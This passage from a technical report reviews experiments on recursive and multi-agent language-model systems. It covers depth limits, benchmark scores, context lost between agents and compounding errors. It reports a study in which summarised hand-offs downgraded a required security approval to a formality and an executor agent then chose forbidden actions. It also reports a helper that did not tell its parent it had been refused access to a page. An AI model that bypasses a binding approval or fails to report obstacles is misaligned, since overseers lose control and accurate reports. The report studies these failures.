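tokens at depth d. With 100 helpers per node and 100,000 tokens per leaf, a second level raises the total from 10 million tokens to 1 billion. This is roughly 750 million words, or 7,500 books of 100,000 words each. Few tasks involve that much text, and a system that can search often skips most of it. On BrowseComp-Plus, a run of the depth-1 RLM cost $0.99 on average. Zhang and colleagues estimate that reading the full input once with GPT-5-mini, the model they used for the helpers, would cost between $1.50 and $2.75. The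 average run therefore cannot have read everything.

Besides coverage, another reason to add levels is that a piece of a task may itself need splitting, and this may not be clear when the root first divides the work. Anthropic's example is a subagent that reviews code and starts another subagent to verify each problem it finds. Depth 1 would also work if the reviewer returned its list of problems and the root started the verifiers, but every finding would then pass through the root's context. Keeping such material out of the main conversation is one of the main reasons to use subagents.

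A designer can also let a helper work for longer instead of giving it helpers of its own. When a Claude Code subagent's context fills up, the system summarises it and the subagent continues. Yang and colleagues proved that this can in principle achieve as much as any fixed number of extra levels.

The risk from each extra level grows quickly. If every agent above the lowest level started 20 subagents, a tree of depth 1 would have 20 subagents, a tree of depth 3 would have 8,420, and a tree of depth 5 would have 3,368,420. A limit on simultaneous runs would spread this work over a longer time without reducing it. Zhang and colleagues name exploding costs from sub-calls as a possible side effect of RLMs and leave the problem to future work. When subagents can already read the whole input, a low default depth limit is an easy precaution, and users with unusual tasks can often raise it.

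## What happened when more depth was allowed

Raising the depth limit on a self-calling system has had mixed results. One level of helpers usually improves answers when a model has to interpret nearly every line of a long text. With two or three levels, some scores rose, some fell, and many changed too little to rule out chance. Most of the researchers set a depth limit but did not report how deep their runs went.

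### How the work grows with the input

The benchmarks in these experiments differ in how much extra work a longer input creates. S-NIAH ("single needle in a haystack") hides one phrase or number in a large amount of unrelated text, so the amount of relevant text stays constant as the input grows.

The OOLONG tasks here use a long list of general-knowledge questions, each with a date and a user number. The model has to sort the questions into six categories by type of answer, such as place, person or number, and then answer a question about the totals, for example whether places are more common than numbers. The list does not label each question's category, and a keyword search cannot identify it reliably, so the model has to interpret nearly every line, and the work grows in proportion to the number of lines.

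OOLONG-Pairs has the same kind of list, but the model must name every pair of users who meet some condition, such as both having asked at least one question about a place or a number. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of users. In one run, Qwen3-Coder found 131 qualifying users, who form 8,515 pairs. But once each line has a category, a program can list the pairs by itself, and Qwen3-Coder wrote one that did so in that run. The work for language models therefore still grows only linearly, and a single level of helpers could in principle do all of it.

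CodeQA consists of multiple-choice questions about a software repository. The evidence for each question is in a few files or documents, however large the collection, as it is for the research questions in BrowseComp-Plus.

| Benchmark | Relevant text | Input length in tokens | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-NIAH | One phrase or number | 8,000 to 1 million | 50 |
| CodeQA | A few files | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 50 |
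| BrowseComp-Plus | A few documents | 6 to 11 million | 150 |
| OOLONG | Nearly every line | 131,000 | 50 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | Nearly every pair of lines | 32,000 | 20 |

### Depths 0 to 3 in the RLM

In the May 2026 version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues ran the RLM at maximum depths from 0 to 3 on every benchmark in the table except S-NIAH. The scores are percentages, and those for OOLONG-Pairs are F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's listed pairs that are correct with the share of all correct pairs that it listed.

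| | No scaffold | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, CodeQA | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
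| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

On CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, most of the improvement comes at depth 0, without any recursion. Searching the text with code raises GPT-5's score on BrowseComp-Plus from 0 to 88%. OpenCode, a coding agent, scored 94% on that benchmark with GPT-5 when the researchers put the documents in a file, which is higher than the RLM's score at any depth.

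On OOLONG, the first level of helpers matters more. Without helpers, at depth 0, the root has to guess each question's category with keyword rules, and GPT-5 did worse than with no scaffold. Helpers can read the questions, and they raised GPT-5's score by 20 points and Qwen3-Coder's by 4.5. Both models also gained on OOLONG-Pairs.

On average, GPT-5 keeps improving beyond depth 1, while Qwen3-Coder gets slightly worse. GPT-5's average score over the four benchmarks rises from 56 at depth 0 to 67, 70 and 71 at depths 1, 2 and 3. Qwen3-Coder's averages at the same four depths are 43, 43, 42 and 41, but its score rises sharply on BrowseComp-Plus and falls sharply on CodeQA and OOLONG. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to syntax errors in the code that Qwen3-Coder and its helpers write.

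Some of these changes could be due to chance. Fisher's exact test gives the probability, p, of a gap at least as large as the observed one if two settings were equally good. On BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-Coder answered 67 of 150 questions correctly at depth 1 and 102 at depth 2, so chance is an unlikely explanation (p < 0.001). On CodeQA, it answered 33 of 50 correctly at depth 0 and 22 at depth 3, which gives a p of about 0.04. Its drop on OOLONG from depth 1 to depth 2 gives a similar p if the scores are treated as 24 and 13 correct answers. These two drops are the largest among many possible comparisons, so a p of 0.04 is weak evidence. A test that compared the same questions at each depth would be more sensitive, but it requires the result for every question.

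For GPT-5, the best evidence that depth helps is OOLONG-Pairs, where its score rises with each increase in depth. But the benchmark has only 20 questions, and the 18-point gain from depth 1 to depth 3 could come from about four questions going from complete failure to complete success. On the other three benchmarks, GPT-5's scores at depths 2 and 3 are within four points of its depth-1 score. The helpers are GPT-5-mini, so extra levels add more work by a weaker model.

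The instructions also change above depth 1, where they add `rlm_query` and an example in which a helper analyses 500 documents. BrowseComp-Plus supplies 1,000 documents, so the example may itself have helped Qwen3-Coder there. Depths 2 and 3 are easier to compare because their instructions describe the same functions. From depth 2 to depth 3, GPT-5's average rose by one point and Qwen3-Coder's fell by 0.3. Both models lost eight to ten points on CodeQA and gained on OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs.

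### Wang's reproduction

In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) repeated part of the RLM experiments with two open-weight models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and also tested a recursion depth of 2. Wang concluded that one level of recursion helps on complex tasks, but a second makes models "overthink".

| | No scaffold | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2, S-NIAH | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
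| Kimi K2, S-NIAH | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

Adding a second level never raised a score, but each score comes from a single run of 20 questions, so one question is worth five points. On S-NIAH, DeepSeek v3.2 answered 17 questions correctly at depth 1 and 14 at depth 2. A gap of that size would often occur by chance if the two depths were equally good (p ≈ 0.45). The drop from 20 correct without the scaffold to 14 at depth 2 is harder to attribute to chance (p ≈ 0.02). The S-NIAH results therefore give some reason to think that an RLM can make a model worse at simple search, but very little reason to think that depth 2 is worse than depth 1.

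The gaps between depths on OOLONG are smaller still, at less than two questions for DeepSeek v3.2 and one for Kimi K2. Even Kimi K2's fall from 86.6% to 60% when Wang added the scaffold is only about five questions. If 86.6% is counted as 17 correct answers, p for that fall is about 0.16.

DeepSeek v3.2's score of 0 without the scaffold is misleading because, according to Wang, the model had found the answers but wrote long explanations instead of the short form that the scoring program expected. The rise from 0 to 42.1% is therefore weak evidence that the RLM improves reasoning, although Wang presents it as confirmation. Wang attributes the zero to "formatting failures under recursive abstraction", but that run involved no recursion. Some of the wrong answers from the RLM runs were also formatting failures.

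Wang's OOLONG inputs were also short, at 1,024 to 65,536 tokens, compared with 131,000 in the main RLM experiments. Kimi K2 could read such texts directly and scored well without the scaffold, so the scaffold had little to add. Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, also found that the RLM often did worse than the plain model on inputs under 131,000 tokens. They used far more questions than Wang, with about 650 OOLONG tasks and about 500 from LongBench-v2, the collection that includes CodeQA.

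### Recursion compared with repeated attempts

Alizadeh and colleagues mainly asked whether recursion explains the RLM's good results. They ran the RLM with and without helpers, using the same two root models as Zhang and colleagues, and found that most of the gain came without helpers. On CodeQA, Qwen3-Coder scored 20% with no scaffold, 53.8% in an RLM without helpers and 59.8% with them, so about 85% of the improvement needed no recursion.

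The later RLM figures support this for CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, where a depth-0 RLM already gets most of the score that a deeper one gets. But the two teams disagree about how helpers affect the score. The table shows how many points an RLM's score changes when it goes from no helpers to one level of them.

| | Alizadeh and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, CodeQA | −5.7 | +4.0 |
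| GPT-5, BrowseComp-Plus | −3.7 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | +2.5 | +20.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | +6.0 | −10.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus | +0.8 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | +6.6 | +4.5 |

On CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, helpers have opposite effects in the two studies for both models. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that a model as strong as GPT-5 may not need helpers, while Qwen3-Coder benefits from them. In the later figures, GPT-5 benefits and Qwen3-Coder does not. Most likely, one level of helpers has little effect on these two benchmarks, and chance or small differences in set-up determine whether scores rise or fall. OOLONG is the only benchmark where helpers improve all four results. Even there, the size of the effect is uncertain, because GPT-5 without helpers scored 50.5% in one study and 36% in the other.

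Alizadeh and colleagues then proposed an alternative to recursion, which they call self-reflective program search. It works like this:

1. The system runs the same question eight times, independently.
2. It finds the most common answer and discards the runs that gave a different one.
3. At each step of a run, the model has stated a confidence v between 0 and 100. The system adds up log(v/100) over the steps and multiplies the sum by the length of the run in tokens. The result is never positive, and it is closest to zero for short, confident runs. The system returns the answer of the run that is closest to zero.

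Unless two answers tie for most common, all the runs left after step 2 have the same answer, and step 3 can't change the result. The method is therefore close to a majority vote over eight runs. Alizadeh and colleagues report that it does better than any one of its three signals alone (agreement, stated confidence or length). If the system follows the definition exactly, its advantage over agreement alone must come from ties.

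| | One run with helpers | Eight runs, no helpers | Eight runs with helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, CodeQA | 59.5 | 74.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5, BrowseComp-Plus | 86.0 | 94.6 | 92.4 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 53.0 | 60.7 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | 59.8 | 59.0 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus | 37.1 | 50.1 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 45.7 | 45.9 | 51.8 |

Eight runs without helpers match or beat one run with helpers in every row but one, where they are 0.8 points behind. The claim that self-reflection can replace recursion is based on this comparison. The waiting time is roughly equal because the eight runs happen in parallel, but the amount of work is not. Comparing the last two columns is fairer to recursion because both involve eight runs. In that comparison, helpers improve four of the six results, including both on OOLONG.

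Repeated attempts may not fully replace a second level of recursion either. On BrowseComp-Plus, a single depth-2 run with Qwen3-Coder scored 68% in the RLM paper, compared with 59.7% for eight depth-1 runs here. The two studies used different set-ups, and neither tested voting across deeper runs.

### How deep the runs went

Gandhi and colleagues saw deeper runs on harder web research questions, which is some evidence that harder tasks need more depth. But the agents chose their own depth, so the pattern does not show how they would have done on the same questions under a lower limit.

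*Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) introduces DOLORES, an agent that writes code to split a task into small steps and can call itself on any of them. The researchers measured recursion depth in 14,148 runs with three models. The deepest level in each run averaged 2.88, and only 12 runs went deeper than 10, all of which finished. (If the researchers count the root as level 1, the average is 1.88 by this report's count.) So models that can go deeper often stop after a few levels. The researchers do not report accuracy at each depth, so it is unclear whether the deeper runs did better.

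DOLORES beat the RLM and three other scaffolds in 11 of 12 comparisons, but permission to recurse was probably not the main reason. Its instructions include five to ten worked examples of how to split tasks like those in each benchmark. When the researchers removed the examples, scores with Qwen3-32B fell by about 70% on average, although the agent could still call itself. On OOLONG questions about long transcripts, the score fell from 0.132 to 0.036 out of 1. The other scaffolds had no such examples, so part of DOLORES's lead may come from its better instructions.

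Very deep runs do occur. *Harness as a Language* (2026) describes a run that had reached depth 69 when it came to an exam question about material from earlier lectures. Each agent had handed the remaining work to a single successor, along with a variable containing the full history. The last agent searched that history and answered correctly. The tree was therefore a single chain, and the run resembles one long task with regular changes of context more than it resembles HCH.

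### A newer model

Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, tested depths of 1, 2 and 3 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which was released in August 2026 and is considerably newer than the models in the RLM experiments. They treat a task as a network of steps, each linked to the earlier steps it relies on. Some links are bridges, meaning that the network would split in two without them. Their system, SAIGE, tries to predict the bridges and starts a helper only there, because a helper on the far side of a bridge needs just one earlier result.

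The experiments tested different depth limits on Deep Research Bench II, a set of research tasks, and AgentIF-OneDay, a set of everyday office and household tasks. They also capped the total number of agents, including the root.

| Maximum agents | Research, depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Everyday tasks, depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55.0 | 54.1 | – | 69.3 | 67.9 | – |
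| 4 | 55.2 | 54.9 | 52.2 | 71.8 | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| 5 | 52.9 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.3 | 58.3 | 58.8 |
| 6 | 53.7 | 48.9 | 49.1 | 64.0 | 60.2 | 56.8 |

Scores fell from depth 1 to depth 2 in all eight comparisons, and from depth 2 to depth 3 in four of six. The gaps on the research tasks are often under a point, but their direction is consistent. Yuan and colleagues saw the same general trend in two other multi-agent systems.

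These results are limited evidence about deep trees because the number of agents was capped. With four agents, a tree can reach depth 3 only as a chain in which each agent has one helper, so every extra level uses an agent that could have worked alongside the others. Depth also did not help with six agents, which allow more branching, but an RLM can start hundreds of helpers. Yuan and colleagues also chose depth 1 and four agents as their default after pilot experiments, so the rest of the system may suit those settings best.

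Yuan and colleagues' results at depth 1 depend heavily on the task. Compared with a single agent, SAIGE at depth 1 raised the score from 51.5 to 55.2 on the research tasks and from 53.6 to 71.8 on the everyday tasks. On Terminal Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, the score fell from 76.7 to 75.5, and three other multi-agent systems lost five to nine points. Yuan and colleagues attribute the differences to how the steps in a task depend on each other. In command-line work, a late step often relies on many earlier ones, so no helper can take over a part without most of the history. The everyday tasks had an average of 2.82 bridges each, which divide a task into about four parts, so one level of helpers is enough.

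### More levels or more capable helpers

In an RLM, raising the limit from 1 to 2 both adds a level and lets the root's helpers run code. Qwen3-Coder's large gain on BrowseComp-Plus came at this step, perhaps because a helper with code can search through hundreds of documents. Raising the limit from 2 to 3 gives those helpers no such new ability, and on average it changed almost nothing. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the helpers were full agents from the start, and adding a second level lowered every score.

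The gain at depth 2 therefore seems to come mostly from more capable helpers rather than from depth itself. The main result that doesn't fit this explanation is GPT-5's steady rise on OOLONG-Pairs, which was measured on 20 questions. More capable helpers can also lower scores, because they give a model that often writes faulty code more chances to do so. This may be why Qwen3-Coder scored lower on OOLONG at depth 2.

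The effect of the first level of recursion is easier to judge. It helped when a model had to interpret a large amount of text or when a task split into nearly independent parts. It did little when code could find the evidence, and the scaffold as a whole tended to hurt performance when the model could already read the entire input well.

Researchers could separate the effect of depth from the effect of running code by letting the helpers in a depth-1 RLM run code but not call helpers of their own. If that system matched the depth-2 RLM under the same instructions, the extra level would be unnecessary. Researchers would also need to record the depth each run reached.

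## How context is lost between levels

A helper receives only what its parent puts in the brief (the message that describes the sub-task), and the parent gets back only the helper's answer. Helpers under the same parent usually don't have access to each other's work. Information can be lost at any of these three points, and every extra level adds more of them.

### A requirement that never reaches the leaves

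Suppose someone asks the root, "What is the least it would cost to feed 50 guests on Saturday and Sunday if every meal must be free of nuts?" The root asks one helper about Saturday and another about Sunday, and tells both that the meals must be free of nuts. Each helper then asks one leaf about lunch and another about dinner. The Sunday helper repeats the requirement to its leaves, but the Saturday helper asks only for the cheapest lunch and the cheapest dinner for 50 guests.

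The caterer offers the same menu on both days. The cheapest lunch is peanut noodles at £400, and the cheapest without nuts is soup at £450. The cheapest dinner has no nuts and costs £600. Saturday's lunch leaf replies "£400", which is the right answer to the question it received. The Saturday helper then returns £1,000 and the Sunday helper returns £1,050, so the root answers £2,050 instead of the correct £2,100.

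The Saturday helper's brief left out the requirement. The leaf's answer then left out the name of the dish, so the helper had no reason to doubt the price. Sunday's lunch leaf had read the same menu and rejected the noodles, but it could not pass this to the Saturday branch. The root can see only a £50 difference between the two days.

### What the parent writes

A parent can also add something false to a brief. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on looking up short lists of facts, such as the publication years of five books. In one arrangement, a single agent searched the web itself. In another, a root without a search tool had to delegate each item to a helper, the same model with a fresh context. Both arrangements averaged 77% accuracy on facts from before the end of the models' training data. On newer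 facts, the single agent scored 75% and the delegating system 66%.

One of the newer books was *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5 asked its helper for the release year of the Lord Huron song with the same title, and the helper correctly replied 2015. GPT-5 often added details like this. When its first brief specified a medium (book, film, song and so on), the medium was right 93% of the time for older books and 6% of the time for newer ones. A single agent makes such guesses too, but it also sees the search results that contradict them.

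Omissions like the one in the catering example also occur in practice. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build AI agents, one system's root delegates the coding to sub-agents. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the root had a required detail but left it out of every message to the sub-agents. Most of these builds were for compliance review, where they averaged 0.18 and the other compliance-review builds averaged 0.44. The true rate is probably higher, because the researchers blamed the sub-agent when the root passed on a detail only after the code was written.

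A hand-off can also mention a requirement without presenting it as binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a reviewer finds that nobody has given the security approval needed to send a document. The hand-off describes the approval as a formality, and the next agent tries to send the document. In the paper's experiments, a reviewer model correctly identified such an obstacle, and an executor model later chose an action without seeing the full policy. When the hand-off stated the obstacle in full, the executor never chose a forbidden action. After a simulated series of summaries, 97.2% of the hand-offs no longer presented the obstacle as binding, and the executor chose a forbidden action in 31.9% of cases.

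These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because a single model response simulated the whole series of summaries and the executor was told to treat mere caveats as non-binding. A second test provides better evidence of the cause. Sun and colleagues ran 64 damaged hand-offs with two executors each, and the executors chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. When the researchers added the full statement of the obstacle to the same hand-offs, the rate fell to zero.

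### What the helper returns

In Yang and colleagues' model, a call returns only its answer, so the parent does not receive the evidence or any record of what went wrong.

Stojanovska and colleagues describe a helper that was refused access to a page on the World Bank's website and didn't report it, so the root kept sending requests that ran into the same obstacle. On items where a website refused access, the single agent got 73% right, compared with 54% for the system that had to delegate. The two sets of items may differ, so some of the gap may come from harder questions.

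It is also hard for a parent to judge an answer without the evidence. In one run, a helper correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the root treated this as an error because it had 2022 in memory. Roots challenged at most 0.3% of correct answers. They more often delegated the same task again immediately, doing so after 6.4% of correct answers about older facts and 8.8% of those about newer ones.

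Asking helpers to report inaccessible pages had mixed results. On GDP figures for 2025, GPT-5's accuracy when it had to delegate rose from 35% to 44%, still far below the 89% it reached as a single agent. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, fell from 73% to 64%.

### What siblings cannot share

Separate helpers may each have to discover that the same website is blocked. This wastes effort, but the parent can still combine their answers if the sub-tasks are independent, as they were in these experiments. Separation does more damage when a conclusion depends on evidence from several branches. If one helper reads that a machine stopped on Tuesday and another reads that a technician changed a filter on Monday, each may omit its fact as unimportant, and the parent then can't connect the two.

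Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured a similar loss in agents that work one after another. The agents played 56 small text games with hidden rules, many of which take more than one attempt to work out. Either a single agent made eight attempts and kept its whole history, or eight agents made one attempt each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters. A note of that length could be enough, because agents given one written by the game's designer nearly always won.

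All six models did worse in the chain. After eight agents, most chains did about as well as a single agent had after four attempts. Liu then varied what the writer of each note could read and what the next agent received. The table shows the results for gpt-6.1-sol on the ten games where its chain lost the most, with scores from 0 to 5.

| What the next agent receives | What the writer of the note can read | Average score |
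|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note | The records of all attempts so far | 3.47 |
| The records of all earlier attempts | No note | 4.29 |
| Its own history, as a single agent | No note | 4.24 |

Starting a fresh agent caused no loss if it received the full record. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. An agent that sees a puzzling event once doesn't know it matters and leaves it out, so the next agent can't compare it with other events. Liu chose these games for their large losses, so the effect here is bigger than usual. Over all 56 games, the scores were 3.77 for the ordinary chain, 4.16 when writers could read the full record, and 4.41 for the single agent.

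The chain resembles the path of an answer up a deep tree, where each parent summarises its helpers' summaries. It models siblings less closely, because each agent in the chain receives something from the one before, while siblings pass nothing directly to each other.

### The magic-number answer

One of Wang's runs shows how hard it can be to tell where context was lost. The task was S-NIAH, the search for a hidden number, and the maximum depth was 2. Wang asked DeepSeek v3.2: "What are all the special magic numbers for unknown mentioned in the provided text?" After 260.5 seconds, it returned the magic numbers of nuclear physics (2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126), which are the numbers of protons or neutrons in unusually stable nuclei. Its answer included an explanation of this stability and the claim that the text mentioned these numbers.

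Wang calls this "context anchoring loss" and concludes that deep recursion made the model stop using the text and answer from its training. The answer almost certainly came from training, but Wang reports only the question, the final answer and the time. Without the calls in between, Wang's account does not show that recursion was the cause.

The root may have sent a helper the question without the text. Or a helper may have searched one piece of the text, found nothing and guessed, leaving the root with no evidence to check the guess. The root may also have answered from memory without calling a helper, in which case no context was lost between levels. Wang does not report how deep this run went.

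The question's wording may have contributed to the error. "Unknown" looks like a placeholder where the name of the hidden number should be, and the model interpreted it as "atomic nuclei". DeepSeek v3.2 answered all 20 questions correctly when it had the text in its own context, so if the wording was the same there, the wording alone did not cause the error. But a helper given this question without the text would have had little besides nuclear physics on which to base an answer. A faulty brief is therefore a plausible explanation, though only a log of what each helper received could confirm it.

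### Repeated summarising and rewriting

Hierarchical merging, a method for summarising very long documents, is closer to a tree than Liu's chain is. A model summarises each section separately, then merges the summaries, over several rounds if necessary, without access to the original text. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) reports that this process can amplify hallucinations (statements with no basis in the source). In tests with Llama 3.1 models on legal and narrative texts, giving the model relevant passages from the original during merging consistently improved the summaries.

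Content can disappear even when nobody asks for a shorter text. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, such as accounting, crystallography and music notation. A model made a reversible change, such as splitting a ledger into files by type of expense. In a new session, the same model was given the result and told to undo the change. After ten round trips, the researchers compared the document with the original, using a different similarity measure for each field.

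| | After 1 round trip | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |

These were the three best models, and the average loss across all 19 was about half. However, 17 of them preserved Python code almost perfectly. Stronger models have appeared since these tests in early 2026, so losses may now be smaller. The results still show that doing well on one hand-off is weak evidence of doing well over ten. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5% and 91.1% after one round trip but ended at 48.3% and 64.1%.

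*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested longer chains with much weaker models, of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models repeatedly translated short English texts into other languages and back. One news item was about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car. After 100 round trips through Thai, it was about a small car that had received $50,000 in compensation. Rephrasing in English also lost facts. Stricter instructions helped, as did lowering the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words less random. At a temperature close to zero, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady.

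A tree of depth 2 or 3 has far fewer hand-offs on any one path than these chains. But Liu's games show that a few hand-offs can be enough to lose a half-formed conclusion, and in the catering example one bad brief is enough.

### Repairs and their price

Yang and colleagues define two small changes to their model that address the brief and the returned answer. With *prompt prefixing*, the root's original question is placed before each helper's own question. The context for Saturday's lunch leaf would then include the requirement that every meal be free of nuts. In a tree with 1,000 helpers, repeating a 500-token question adds 500,000 tokens of reading. If the prompt includes a long document, a scaffold can repeat only the instructions, because repeating everything would defeat the purpose of splitting the work. Prefixing also doesn't pass on requirements that emerge lower down. If the Saturday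 helper finds that the venue has no kitchen, it still has to include that in the briefs for its leaves.

*Question preservation* keeps the text of each sub-question in the parent's context. In the basic model, the text of a call disappears when the call starts, and the parent later sees only the answer. With preservation, the Saturday helper would see its request for the cheapest lunch next to the reply "£400", and could notice that the request did not mention nuts. Every sub-question kept this way lengthens the parent's context. An RLM does something similar by default, because the root's code stays in its history, but if a loop writes hundreds of questions, the history may show only their template.

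Another fix is to pass a pointer or a variable instead of a paraphrase. The Saturday helper could give its leaves a reference to the original requirements, which they could read word for word. However, this only works if a leaf has a tool to open the reference and uses it, and the text then takes up room in the leaf's context. The plain helpers in a default RLM have no such tool, so the root's code has to paste the variable's contents into their prompts.

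For long-running agents, Liu recommends a version of this in which the system stores the raw record outside the context and gives it to whoever writes the next summary. On each model's worst games, this recovered 70% of the loss for gpt-6.1-sol and 82% for gpt-6-astra, though the writer needs enough room in its context to read the record. Longer notes also helped. Raising gpt-6.1-sol's limit from 300 to 1,500 characters increased its average score on its ten worst games from 1.65 to 3.83. Changing the writer's instructions, such as asking it to list what was confirmed and what was still open, made little difference.

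A helper could also ask its parent for clarification, but the parent must still be available, and the exchange lengthens both contexts. In a system with only calls and returns, the helper has to return its question as if it were an answer, and the parent then has to start a new helper with a better brief. The helper must also notice that something is missing. The leaf in the Saturday example probably would not have asked, because "What is the cheapest lunch for 50 guests?" looks complete.

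### Why HCH acquired pointers and dialogue

In weak HCH, each copy of Hugh also sees only its own question, and its parent gets only the answer. The copies have the same memories and way of thinking, so one Hugh may be able to guess what another meant. But in *Lost in Delegation*, the root and its helpers were also the same model, and that did not prevent the faulty briefs.

Ought introduced pointers to data because a question can hold only so much information. If every copy has 15 minutes and must receive all its information in the question, HCH can't sort a list of a million items, because the first copy couldn't take in the whole list in that time. With pointers, a copy can pass on data without looking at it, or open just the part it needs. To summarise a book, for example, it could read the first few sentences and give another copy a pointer to the rest. Pointers also prevent bad paraphrases,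 because the receiver can open the original.

Christiano's strong HCH introduced dialogue, which lets a parent ask a helper for details missing from its first answer. For example, a parent that receives "£400" can ask the same helper which dish it chose. This requires keeping the helper's state after it replies. Ought notes that nobody can save and restore a person's state of mind, so a real experiment would have to give the first worker's notes to another worker and lose anything not written down. Software can save a language model's context exactly, as Claude Code does to resume a subagent.

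No copy sees the whole tree of questions. Ought worried that every copy might act sensibly on what it sees while the overall computation fails, and proposed a command that turns the tree into data that copies can inspect. A copy that didn't know which unit to use in its answer could then look at the questions above it instead of asking its parent. But a large tree is too big for one copy to read, so the copies would have to divide up the inspection too. Ought acknowledged that they might do this well only if they could already solve complex problems by splitting them into small pieces.

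## How errors combine on the way up the tree

A helper can return a wrong answer because its brief left something out or because it made a mistake. Whether the wrong answer spoils the root's answer depends on what each parent does with the replies it receives. If any single mistake spoils the result, large trees almost always fail, even when each node is very reliable.

### If every node has to be right

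The simplest calculation assumes that the root is right only if every node is right, and that each node errs with the same probability e, independently of the others. A tree with N nodes is then fully correct with probability (1 − e)^N. With a branching factor of 4 and e = 1%, this gives:

| Depth | Nodes | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 95% |
| 2 | 21 | 81% |
| 3 | 85 | 43% |
| 4 | 341 | 3% |

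Depth matters here only because it adds nodes. A root with 340 helpers has a depth of 1 and is also fully correct 3% of the time, while a chain of five nodes has a depth of 4 and is fully correct 95% of the time. An RLM that starts hundreds of helpers in one loop is as prone to error as a deep tree with the same number of nodes, if its answer depends on every reply.

The calculation also keeps e fixed, which is probably too pessimistic. Splitting a question should make the pieces easier, so nodes in a deeper tree may err less often. Even so, e would have to fall from 1% to about 0.03% for the depth-4 tree to be right 90% of the time.

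### Parents that tolerate or catch mistakes

In the multiplication tree, a wrong reply makes the total wrong unless another error happens to cancel it. Some wrong replies in the stone game are harmless. With a pile of four, the correct "yes" depends only on the "no" for a pile of three, so a mistake about the pile of two doesn't change the answer.

A comparison of totals can be correct despite many more mistakes. Zhang and colleagues describe an OOLONG run in which Qwen3-Coder had to work out which of two categories was more common among 3,182 questions. The code for its final count covered only about 1,000 of them, which would have put an exact count far off, but the model still chose the right category.

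A parent may also notice a wrong reply and get a better one. Let s be the probability that a helper's wrong answer slips past its parent and makes the parent's answer wrong. If every parent has b helpers, the probability q_d that a tree of depth d returns a wrong answer is

q_d = 1 − (1 − e)(1 − s·q_{d−1})^b, with q₀ = e.

When s = 1, this reduces to the first calculation. With four helpers per parent and e = 1%, a depth-4 tree is right 75% of the time if parents catch half of the wrong replies, and 97% of the time if they catch four in five. Each level multiplies the error rate of the level below by roughly b × s and then adds e. The error rate levels off if b × s is less than 1, but if b × s is more than 1, it keeps growing until the tree is usually wrong. If parents catch four in five wrong replies, it stays below 5% at any depth.

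*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) contains a theorem about the one-level case. If n agents make independent errors and nobody checks their results, the whole system fails at most n times as often as a single agent. If a central agent detects and corrects a share d of the errors, this limit falls to n × (1 − d).

Real errors are not always independent, because agents can pick them up from each other. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted an error in the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents had adopted it after each message. In chains, the error spread one agent at a time. In the paper's mathematical model, an agent is more likely to adopt the error if it receives it from several others. A parent might similarly accept a false claim if three helpers repeat it from the same website and the parent treats their agreement as confirmation.

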